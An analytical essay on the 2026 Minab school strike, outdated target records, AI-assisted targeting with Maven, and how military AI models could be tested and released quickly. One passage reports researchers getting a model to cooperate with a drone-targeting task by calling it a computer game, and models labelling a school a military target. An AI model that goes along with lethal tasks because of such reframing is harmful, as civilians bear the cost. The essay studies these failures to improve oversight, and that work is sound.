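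Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data. But a contractual division of labor doesn't help if the people using the software believe the work is divided differently. Palantir has since built a tool into Maven that checks for reasons to disqualify a target.

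Claude's role is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. No public evidence shows that any AI system chose the school on its own.

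Albergotti's sources blame only people. They say analysts missed both the changes in the imagery and public information about the school, an error they think AI would be unlikely to make. They are probably right that the error began with people, but their account appeared in March, six months before officials described the misplaced trust in Maven. The two explanations are compatible, because people created the false record and other people assumed that software would catch it.

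### Did speed remove the check?

Satellite images, missile fragments and the school's own website show beyond reasonable doubt that an American missile hit a working school that had been separate from the base for about ten years. The evidence for the alerts, the haste and the reliance on Maven comes from anonymous officials, some of whom were describing a report the public can't read. Their accounts agree with one another, and the Pentagon has not denied them.

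The claim that speed removed the check is an inference from those accounts. Burak Oktenli makes it most directly in *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for the British think tank RUSI, which argues that compressing the targeting cycle to seconds removed the time when someone would have checked the data.

There is good evidence that haste mattered. Officials say the order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalize targets, and two sources blame the rush for the decision to ignore the alerts. But the record had been wrong for years before the rush, and several reviews done without time pressure had failed to correct it. Some kind of check also remained in place, since commanders saw the alerts and had the authority to proceed anyway. Speed seems to have made the alerts easier to ignore, but a slower campaign under the same rules might have hit the same school.

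Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon started a program in 2022 to map where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. CENTCOM's team was cut from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Officials attribute the lack of review partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning, and they don't know whether a review would have caught the error. Having intelligence agencies vet a target also remained optional for the commander. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a war.

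### The comparison with Operation Midnight Hammer

Oktenli contrasts Minab with Operation Midnight Hammer, the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes, while a submarine fired Tomahawks at Isfahan. Planners had chosen the targets, matched a weapon to each and set the number of bombs well in advance, so the pilots were carrying out decisions made without time pressure.

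One objection is that this was a far easier problem, because intelligence agencies had watched three famous sites for years, whereas the 2026 campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. Oktenli accepts that scale explains part of the difference, but argues that it doesn't explain Minab. The school was not hard to find. The failure was that the process didn't require anyone to check whether nine-year-old data was still accurate.

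The reply is mostly right, but it needs amending in light of CNN's report about the alerts. The system did prompt people to ask, but nobody had to answer before the strike could go ahead. Oktenli also overstates the contrast by treating the 2026 targets as improvised. Much of the opening list came from long planning, and Albergotti's sources describe the Minab compound as a deliberate target, chosen in advance. In this respect it was closer to Fordow than to a launcher that appears for half an hour, which makes the missing check harder to excuse.

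Oktenli proposes that operations at any tempo should include a point where an outsider can check who approved the strike and whether the data were current. Oktenli does not claim that a military can script every operation.

Allies have a particular interest in checking these facts. In a coalition, a national commander can often play a "red card," which means refusing to take part in a strike that breaks that country's rules. A red card is useless if the ally has no time to see the target and the evidence. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian officer in a partner's headquarters who has 90 seconds to authorize a strike. The legal officer gets 30 of those seconds, and neither knows whether their own country's standard or the partner's applies.

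Extra seconds to review the Minab target would not have helped such an officer, because the screen would have shown an IRGC naval facility and only the age of the evidence could have raised a doubt. Allies could receive the list of fixed targets days ahead, with the date and origin of every source, and use their red cards (national vetoes) then.

### An expiry date for target data

A force could turn the ignored alert into a block by giving every target record an expiry date. The limits in this version are examples.

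| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The date of the newest image or report that shows how this particular building is used. A review that adds no new evidence does not restart it. |
| Time limit | 30 days for a building within 500 meters of homes or public buildings, 180 days for an isolated military site. |
| On expiry | The software will not assign a weapon to the building. |
| Renewal | A named analyst compares a new image with the oldest one on file, searches public maps and websites, answers any open remark about the site in other systems, and records the present use in the main database. |
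| Exception | The commander may approve one expired target at a time, in writing, if evidence from the past 24 hours shows the enemy using that building to attack. |

The rule would have blocked the Minab school as a target years before the war. To renew the record, an analyst would have had to look at a new image showing the wall, the entrances and the playground, and the public search would very likely have turned up the school's website. Without the words "this particular building", an analyst could have used new evidence of activity at the naval base to renew the school's record along with the base's. The commander could not have used the exception without recent evidence of an attack from the school.

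The same rule could prevent an error like the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which the attackers reportedly used an outdated map. But it would miss families who moved into an empty barracks last week. It could also fail if the old label influences what the analyst sees in a new image, so the software should hide the label until the analyst has described the building.

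Software can do some of the searching. CENTCOM has added public data on where civilians are and now uses AI to check what a building is for, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Some defense officials still privately consider a repeat of the strike on a school in Iran likely. An automated search should be allowed to suspend a record but not to renew one, because finding no sign of a school online doesn't prove there isn't one.

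The time needed to renew records depends on how many have expired. If 400 of 1,000 planned targets have expired records and each renewal takes two hours, the work comes to 800 hours, which 20 analysts on ten-hour days could finish in four days once they had the images. It could take much longer. When the United States began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, the critical ones took more than a year. If "several thousand" means 3,000 and the work took a year, the pace was about 250 a month, and 400 records would take around seven weeks. That effort used satellites and gathered several kinds of intelligence, so a narrower check on whether each building is still military should be faster.

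Either figure is manageable in a war that a country plans for months. After a surprise attack it might not be, and the force would have to begin with the 600 current targets while analysts worked through the rest. The enemy could use some of the other 400 sites in the meantime, and some of the force's own troops might die as a result. Most of the renewals would also just confirm the existing record. If 1 percent of the 400 expired sites had become civilian, the analysts would do 200 hours of work for each of the four they found.

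## What testing a model can prove

Model validation is evidence from tests that a system performs well enough for a stated use under stated conditions. A force needs this evidence to know how often the software mistakes a truck for a missile launcher. A current record can establish that a building is still a barracks, but it doesn't measure the software's errors.

A validation claim should specify a use, a setting and an error rate. "Maven is accurate" specifies none of these. A commander could rely on a claim such as "Version 7 of the vision model, when used to find truck-mounted launchers in daytime satellite images of dry, open country, misses fewer than 10 percent of the launchers and raises fewer than one false alarm per ten square kilometers." That claim would not cover using the same model on images of forest, even if the software were unchanged.

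### Security approvals and vendors' scores

Officials must grant software an authority to operate before it can run on a military network. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that this security accreditation determines only whether the software would put the network at risk. A model that mislabels every truck as a launcher could still pass. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The authorization gave staff access to more models, but it is not evidence of how well any of them would work in a targeting cell.

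A single authorization can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the vendor has often replaced the version under review. Kane and Chaudhry would therefore make provisional security approval the default for models that change quickly, as long as a separate test of what the model can do stays in place. That seems sensible, since a faster security review sacrifices little accuracy if someone else is checking for it.

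A vendor's benchmark is closer to validation because it measures performance. But the vendor chooses the images and the scoring rules, and has a product to sell. Even if the vendor scores the model honestly, the result applies only to images like the vendor's own. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon relies on such scores because it lacks its own means of testing.

The word "validation" causes some confusion here because in machine learning, a validation dataset is the data developers use to adjust a model's settings during training. It usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a high score on it is a sign that the training went well, but weak evidence of how the model will perform on a battlefield.

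### Testing the model and its users

American programs distinguish developmental from operational testing. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, and the results help them and the officials managing the purchase. In operational testing, the people who will use the system try it in realistic conditions to find out whether they can do their job with it.

The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) advises government test teams on developmental testing, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) sets procedures for the operational tests that follow. A companion guidebook for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) covers Directive 3000.09.

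Under the manual's most useful rule, developers and testers share one test set so that both measure the model the same way, and testers keep an independent set that developers never see. The independent set can't contain any item from the other sets, and it must include possible faulty inputs and kinds of examples that were absent from training.

The manual also requires testers to evaluate the model together with its users and the rest of the system. Maven's first field trial, in Somalia in 2017, supports this requirement. The algorithm assessed each frame of drone video separately, so it might find a truck in one frame and miss it in the next. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, told Hendrix that the labels flickered on and off and appeared on everything in view. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the tool. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*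 (Kraus, 2026) reports that the operators disconnected it.

The team also had to choose how to mark a person on the screen. A box leaves the person visible, but a solid blob can hide a weapon on their shoulder. A test of the algorithm alone would give both designs the same score.

The opposite problem appeared once people trusted the software. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If most users work that way, the person and the model together make nearly the same mistakes as the model alone. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise treats the person and the machine as a single system with its own limits.

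The manual focuses on models that learn from labeled examples, such as Maven's vision models. It excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, and the Department of Defense guidebook describes generative AI testing as still "in its infancy." A language model that summarizes target folders therefore falls outside the most detailed American rules. Such a model is hard to test partly because it does many tasks, and a good result on one is poor evidence about another. Some of its outputs, such as a proposed plan, may also have no correct answer to score them against.

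### Maven's public results

The best-known test of Maven comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. This was still the most recent public test result in August 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and no accuracy figure from the war with Iran is public. They also argue that nobody inside the program knows how many of Maven's identifications in that war were correct, but outsiders can't confirm this.

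Newer public figures measure how many people use Maven or how fast it works, so an inaccurate system could produce the same numbers. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, an official said that language models had made targeting five times faster and let the United States find and hit 5,000 targets a day.

A single percentage may also not show what the testers counted. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that an early version of Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, rising to around 80 percent after just over a week of updates. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Figures like these can both be true. Suppose a video contains 100 vehicles, and the model finds 60 of them but also labels 80 rocks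 and trees as vehicles. It has found 60 percent of the vehicles, but 80 of its 140 labels, or 57 percent, are wrong.

For the same reason, the 80 percent figure from 2017 is not evidence that Maven had become worse by 2024. The 2017 trial involved people, cars and types of building in video from one small drone. A fair comparison would need the same objects, images and scoring.

Analysts may do better with the software even though it scored 60 percent to their 84. On one drone feed, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found the shepherd in less than a second. If the model's errors and the analysts' errors were unrelated, at least one of the two would be right about 94 percent of the time, but someone would still have to work out which answer was right when they disagreed. Only a test of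 analysts using the software can measure how well they perform with it.

The setting in which a model is tested matters at least as much as its average score. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rates fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Maven's training data emphasized deserts. An overall score can hide such a gap. If a test contained 900 images from Afghanistan and 100 from the Philippines, the overall success rate would be 66 percent, and a commander in Manila who saw only that figure would not know that the local rate was 30 percent.

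### How many error-free trials it takes

A model that correctly identifies every object in a test may still have a true error rate above zero, because a short test can miss rare mistakes. If the true error rate is *p* and the test has *n* independent trials, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the highest value of *p* that would still give a perfect result in *n* tests at least 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

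After 300 error-free trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that a model's error rate is below about 1 percent. To show at the same confidence that it makes fewer than one error in 1,000, they need about 3,000 error-free trials. If the model makes one error in *n* trials, the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim takes about 4,700 trials. A model that made one error in 1,000 would still make about 13 errors across the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign.

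Good models can also fail this standard. One that errs only once in 10,000 objects has about a 26 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 trials. Developers will understandably want to try again, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence. A model that errs once in 1,000 objects has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials by luck. If a company submits 20 versions with that error rate, and testers use new objects each time, the chance that at least one gets a perfect result is 64 percent. Reusing the same objects is worse if the company can see them, because its engineers can correct the mistakes on those objects without improving the model elsewhere, which is why the manual's test set is hidden.

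**Trials that are not independent.** The 3/*n* rule assumes that each trial provides new information. A drone that films at 30 frames a second records 3,000 images of one parked truck in 100 seconds. If the model recognizes the truck in one frame, it will probably recognize it in most of the others, so the 3,000 images provide little more information than a single trial.

A more realistic test might use 30 launchers and 100 images of each. In the worst case, the model gets either all the images of a launcher right or all of them wrong. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

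Milder overlap also weakens the evidence considerably. A standard approximation estimates the number of independent trials by dividing the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of images per launcher and *r* is the correlation between errors on the same launcher. With 100 images per launcher and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 275 independent trials, which gives a bound of 1.1 percent. A test report that gives the number of images but omits the number of different vehicles, places and days can therefore make the evidence look ten times stronger than it is.

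### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a low error rate can mislead a commander if real targets are rare, as with Patriot's alarms in 2003. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, and it finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

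| | Real targets | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 |

The detector has raised 293 flags, and only 95 of them are right. The Department of Defense manual requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. The detector's recall, the share of real targets it finds, is 95 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 32 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all objects it classifies correctly, is 98 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99 percent.

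Precision depends on how common targets are where the detector is used. If a vendor tests the same detector on 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects, it will raise 4,750 correct flags and 100 false ones, for a precision of 98 percent. That figure is accurate for this test, but far fewer than half the objects in a real valley are missile launchers. For nine in ten flags to be correct in the original example, the developer would have to cut the share of non-targets that the detector flags from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

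*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven entered use in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometer it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometers would give analysts 1,000 false detections to dismiss, however many real targets it also found.

A second sensor can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If both sensors have the error rates in the table and a force acts only on objects that both flag, it will act on about 90 real targets and 4 other objects. It will also miss roughly five more targets than it would with one sensor. Two cameras looking through the same fog would help much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

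### Why good results fail to transfer

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is tested and those in which it is used. It can come from nature, as with the jungle in the Philippines, or from the war itself. In Ukraine, Maven's models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. A human analyst can usually tell that a burned hull used to be a tank, but a model trained on pictures of intact tanks may have learned to depend on the turret.

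Engineers testing an aircraft can measure it at several speeds and estimate its behavior in between, because they know from physics where it will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that machine-learning models often have no equivalent theory. A slight change in an image can produce a completely different answer, and such failures can occur anywhere within normal conditions, not only at their edges. Standard test plans, which sample some conditions and estimate the rest, therefore tend to make these models look more predictable than they are.

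The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can look for the worst cases by starting with an image the model classifies correctly and having software alter the viewing angle, lighting or background. The software keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake and repeats until it finds one. This method can find a failure that 3,000 random images would miss, but it can't show how often that failure will happen in the field, so testers still need random testing. For some models, mathematicians can also calculate a limit on the worst possible error.

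**Decoys and an adapting enemy.** Suppose that 200 of the 9,900 harmless objects in the earlier example are decoy launchers, and the detector flags 80 percent of them. It still finds 95 of the 100 real targets, but it now raises 354 false flags, so only about one flag in five is right. A test without decoys would not reveal the extra false flags. Decoys can also defeat the two-sensor rule if the enemy gives them a realistic heat source or radio signal.

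An adapting enemy is a deeper problem for the 3/*n* rule. The rule applies to objects drawn at random from the same population as the test objects, and an enemy doesn't choose at random. If a model fails on the 1 percent of launchers that are covered with a certain kind of net, the enemy can put that net on all of them. The error rate then rises from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent without any change in the model. The manual therefore requires tests to include attempts to deceive the model and to corrupt its data. These tests cover only the tricks that the testers think of, so an error rate measured before a war should become less reliable as the war goes on.

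Retraining is the obvious response, and it can work. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that the Maven team collected new satellite images of Ukraine and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The algorithms then began to find the Russian tanks lining up outside Kyiv. However, a retrained model that now recognizes tanks in snow may make new mistakes in sunshine, so testers have to repeat the old tests as well as run the new ones. The manual requires their plans to record each version of the model and state how often training takes place.

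A model also needs a new test when it is moved to different equipment. Developers tried to adapt Maven's algorithms to drones, fed them large amounts of data on Chinese ships, and showed that the algorithms could sometimes recognize a destroyer. Manson reports that automatic target recognition on these drones has still not succeeded, partly because it is hard to fit the software to many different aircraft. Some planners would accept more errors at sea than on land because they assume civilian ships would have had time to leave the area. This is an assumption about the base rate of civilian ships, and a few fishing boats that stayed behind could make it badly wrong.

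### What imagery accreditation covers

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images for the military, has its own process for approving AI models that work with imagery. The agency launched it as a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM (NGA, 2024). This accreditation has a different purpose from the security accreditation that lets software onto a network.

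Assessors in the NGA process evaluate "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures." This is valuable because a team that let its test images leak into the training data can report an excellent score that is little evidence of how the model will perform on new images. When NGA announced its chief AI officer, it described the aim as reliable, safe and trustworthy models under a standardized framework.

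A sound procedure can produce a model that works well in deserts and poorly in snow, with a report that accurately records both results. NGA's launch announcement sets no minimum accuracy. NGA accreditation gives a commander good reason to trust a model's test report more, but the commander should still read the report to see where the model performs poorly.

The agency has since opened the process to more companies. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) describes a campaign for computer-vision models that ran until July 21, while NGA's deputy director was asking industry to supply AI the agency couldn't build itself. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* says the process takes 90 days. That is enough time to examine a company's methods and run a large set of stored images, but if the process starts in April, it can't include a winter.

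NGA also took over Maven's imagery AI in 2022 and lists faster adoption among the benefits of accreditation. Its staff know the subject better than almost anyone, but NGA is not a fully independent judge because it runs such models and wants more of them. Kane and Chaudhry propose that universities and federally funded research centers do part of the testing on classified operational data, compare each model with human analysts, and repeat the tests for every new version. Accreditation covers a developer's methods, and these tests would measure what its model does. They are especially needed now that the Pentagon's operational test office has lost about half its staff.

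### What a commander needs from the test report

The manual already requires a model card, which describes a model's intended use, limits and test results, and a data card, which records where the data came from and how the developers processed it. It also requires the test strategy to include a plan for noticing changes that call for another test. To set a decision boundary, a commander needs this information broken down by the conditions in which the system will operate.

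For Gatehouse, the fictional air base defense system, the most dangerous error would be mistaking a friendly helicopter with a failed transponder for an attack drone in a thermal image. A useful report on the thermal classifier might contain the following.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Version 4.2 of the classifier, with the camera and confidence threshold in use at the base. |
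| Use and setting | Telling attack drones from crewed aircraft at night, at distances of up to 8 kilometers. |
| Test items | Recordings of 320 helicopter flights and 400 drone flights, one recording per flight. Independent testers held them, and the developer never saw them. |
| Helicopters, clear nights | 300 flights, none classified as a drone. Upper bound on the error rate: 1 percent. |
| Helicopters, fog | 20 flights, none classified as a drone. Upper bound: 14 percent. |
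| Drones, all weather | 380 of 400 recognized. Upper bound on the miss rate: about 7 percent. |
| Worst case found | In simulation, a helicopter flying straight at the camera with its engine exhaust hidden was classified as a drone. |
| Test with users | In night-shift exercises, duty officers stopped 51 of 60 simulated attacks on helicopters that the software had misclassified. |
| Retest required | After any change to the software, camera or threshold, or when a new type of drone or helicopter appears in the area. |

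The two helicopter results look equally good if the report gives only the number of mistakes, because both are zero. The upper bounds show that the commander knows far less about how the model performs in fog. A reasonable boundary would require the duty officer's decision in fog and allow automatic fire on clear nights, except in the lanes that helicopters use to land. The worst case is a reason to exclude those lanes, because a returning helicopter may well fly straight at the camera.

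After reading the report, the commander still has to decide whether a possible error rate of 1 percent is acceptable. The risk is small compared with that of letting attack drones through if a helicopter returns with a dead transponder twice a year, but not if the base's transponders fail every week.

To reach the same 1 percent bound in fog, testers would need about 280 more flights without a mistake. A base with 30 foggy nights a year and one suitable flight on each would take more than nine years to record them. It could use recordings from other bases, but someone would have to show that their fog, cameras and helicopters were similar enough to its own.

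## Keeping validation disciplined when deployment is rushed

Testing of this kind can take months or years, but American policy now allows 30 days. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, directed its chief digital and AI officer to get the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to users within 30 days of public release. The strategy also makes this speed a primary criterion for buying models. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued in June, repeated the target.

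The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with security approvals, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. "We are blowing up these barriers," Hegseth said in a speech quoted by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The Pentagon will judge its AI projects by how fast they deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Mission effects could include accuracy, but the Pentagon's strategy doesn't define them. A program manager who wants a good monthly report therefore has a much stronger reason to release a model early than to find out how often it is wrong.

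### Fewer people to run the tests

Hegseth had already cut back the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in May 2025. The order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said that redundant and non-essential work was slowing weapons delivery.

Accounts of the staffing cut at the Pentagon's testing office differ because they start from different totals. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 people and that the order left 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, or about half. But the office was authorized to have 126 civilians, so by that measure keeping 30 is a 76 percent cut. Staffing recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to a GAO audit cited in Military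 Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year. That drop probably overstates the loss of oversight, because the GAO found that some programs had finished testing or been canceled. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route to the field, which is more worrying. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it did not identify any case where this had happened.

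Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the staff cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since each service keeps its own testers. This is less reassuring for a language model than for a new missile, because no part of the Pentagon has much experience testing language models.

Outsiders also see less of the results. The test office now requires a Pentagon access card to read its annual reports, including ones that had been public for years. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Critics see an effort to avoid oversight. The security worry is reasonable, but a shorter public report would address it.

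Congress tried to add testing capacity through the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which provided for a testing sandbox, a cross-functional team to evaluate models, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for AI oversight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the deadlines for all three had passed by mid-August 2026 and none of them existed.

### Whether delay is the greater risk

The Pentagon argues that slow approval moves risk from the office to the battlefield. Hegseth said in November 2025 that he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A later strategy for warships and Marine units repeats this judgment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The argument has considerable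 merit, because soldiers who defend a base with last year's drone detector are at greater risk for every month that a better one spends in review.

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers had to go, but they object that a board's power to waive rules doesn't fix a shortage of engineers, computers and test methods. They add that haste can slow adoption, because operators bypass tools they don't trust, as the first Maven users in Somalia did. The department also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which suggests the rules were not the only obstacle.

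Whether to test a new model before deploying it depends on how likely it is to be worse than the old one and how soon anyone would notice. Suppose a force uses a model on 340 targets a day, and a new version will make either 2 fewer errors per 100 targets or 2 more. Suppose also that a 14-day test would always show which. If the new version is better, waiting for the test leads to about 95 avoidable errors. If it is worse and nobody notices for 90 days, skipping the test leads to about 610 extra errors. Testing therefore results in fewer errors on average if the chance of a worse version is above about 13 percent. If monitoring would expose the problem within 14 days, testing is worth the delay only if that chance is above 50 percent.

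The argument for fast deployment is much stronger for a force that closely monitors its models in use. It is also stronger for office work, where a bad summary only wastes time. The Pentagon could keep the 30-day goal for tools that draft memos and allow more time for any tool that affects targeting.

Testers might also be able to start before the 30 days begin. An executive order of June 2 lets developers submit frontier models for government review before public release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, and military testers could start then if they had access. But submission is voluntary, so a force can't plan on early access.

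### A pipeline and its shortcuts

Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to flag target folders with outdated or contradictory evidence, and the vendor releases a new version. The staff need a fixed sequence of steps between that release and general use, and each step needs a safeguard against the shortcut that people in a hurry will want to take.

Before anyone runs the new version, the staff write down the scores it must reach. Here the test has 300 flawed folders and 300 sound ones, and the new version may miss no more than 8 of the flawed ones, so that testers can be 95 percent confident that its true miss rate is below 5 percent. If it misses 11, someone under deadline pressure will say that 11 is close enough, or find another measure on which the new version did better. Even if two versions are equally good, the new one has a 99.9 percent chance of coming out ahead on at least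 one of ten unrelated measures, leaving ties aside. To prevent this, someone outside the program should hold a signed and dated list of pass marks. Changing a mark after seeing the results should void the test.

Testers have to keep the test folders hidden from developers, like the hidden set that the Pentagon's test manual requires, even though developers could repair the model fastest by seeing the folders it got wrong. Testers should report only totals for each kind of flaw, and should run the model on government computers so that the folders never reach the vendor. They also need to replace some folders after each test. If a new version arrives every month and testers replace a third of the set, they need 200 new folders a month. Establishing the right answer takes two hours per folder, which adds up to full-time work for two or three analysts. If a headquarters waits for a new model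 before assigning them, the new folders won't be ready for most of that month.

Testers should repeat the test after every change to the system, and those who skip it usually do so by calling the change minor. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that the research institute Vals AI tested 14 current models on drone scenes and on satellite images of Minab. Results varied widely between developers. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in Minab as a military target in 69 percent of the regular trials, though the images were recent and one showed children on a playground. When the researchers described the drone task as a computer game, GPT-6 Astra's rate of cooperation rose from 6 to 92 percent. Vals AI did not measure accuracy in combat, but its results are good evidence that a few words in the instructions can matter as much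 as a new model. The targeting software should therefore block any combination of model, instructions and data sources that has not passed testing.

A version that passes then runs beside the old one on live folders. The staff see only the old version's flags, while testers compare the two. If the versions disagree on 5 percent of 340 folders a day, the testers have 17 disagreements to judge, which takes less than three hours at ten minutes each. Suppose that after seven days the new version was right in 75 of 119 disagreements and the old one in 44. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The testers shouldn't know which version gave which answer. They should also check a sample of the folders on which the versions agree, since both may make the same mistake.

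One cell then starts using the new version. Other cells will ask for it too, especially if it has a good reputation, and program managers who report user numbers every month will want to agree. Access controls can restrict the new version to the first cell until the trial ends.

Monitoring is easy to neglect after a successful launch because the staff who do it are needed for the next launch. Supervisors can plant 20 flawed folders a day in the queue and count how many the model fails to flag. Five days gives 100 planted folders, and an alarm can be set to go off at 7 or more misses. If a change in the incoming data raised the miss rate from 3 to 10 percent, the alarm would have about an 88 percent chance of going off in the first full five-day period. If nothing had changed, the chance would be about 3 percent in each period. To keep the monitoring going, permission to use that version of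 the model should lapse whenever a weekly report is missing.

When the alarm goes off, the software should return to the old version automatically. If it only displays a warning, busy commanders can dismiss it, as they reportedly did with the alerts about old records before the Minab strike. The contract should require the vendor to keep the old version available rather than delete it to free up computers, and staff should rehearse the switch. Switching back doesn't correct advice the new version has already given, so the software also has to list every open target the new version assessed and send those back for review. If the enemy has changed tactics, the old version may be failing as well, and people will have to read the folders themselves.

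Finally, someone independent has to be able to stop the release. Under pressure, an organization may give this job to someone whose boss answers for the deadline. The Pentagon's arrangement is similar. Its Responsible AI Division belongs to the chief digital and AI office, which now sits under the under secretary for research and engineering, as The Vanguard USA reports. The same under secretary runs the Barrier Removal Board. A better arrangement would put the tester in a separate chain of command and let a named senior commander overrule the tester only in writing and for a limited time. Congress would have to put the tester's power in a statute to keep the board from waiving it. Even a statute would not fully protect that power, since the test office kept its legal duties in 2025 but lost the staff to perform them.

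### Fitting the work into 30 days

For the folder-reading model, the schedule might look like this.

| Days | Work | Could more staff shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Sign the pass marks, fill the sealed test set, record the old version's scores and agree on terms with the vendor. | This work has to be finished before day 1. |
| 1–2 | Install the new version on an isolated network and record exactly what it contains. | A little. |
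| 3–5 | Run and score the sealed test. | Yes. Computers do most of it. |
| 3–12 | Check security, complete the legal review, train users, and try to mislead the model with forged reports and hidden instructions. | Yes. Separate teams can do all of this at the same time as the sealed test. |
| 6–12 | Test analysts working with the new version on practice folders. | Partly. Each analyst still needs time to learn its habits. |
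| 13 | The independent tester compares the results with the pass marks. | No. |
| 14–20 | Run both versions on live folders. | No. Live work supplies only about 17 disagreements a day. |
| 21–29 | One cell uses the new version, with planted folders in the queue. | No. The alarm needs five days of results, and some problems appear only with practice. |
| 30 | The independent tester approves wider release, extends the trial or stops it. | No. |

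A large team might finish the work of days 3 to 12 in a week. Cutting the seven days of live comparison in half would save less than it seems, because it would leave fewer disagreements to judge by. If the new version were right in 38 of 60 disagreements, the same share as before, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. The testers could get more disagreements quickly by replaying last month's folders, but that wouldn't reveal a problem with this month's data.

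The schedule leaves no time to repair a version that fails the sealed test on day 5 and retest it on fresh folders, so that version will miss the deadline. This should be treated as an ordinary result, and the old version should stay in use. If "deployed" means that some users have the model, this schedule meets the Pentagon's target on day 21.

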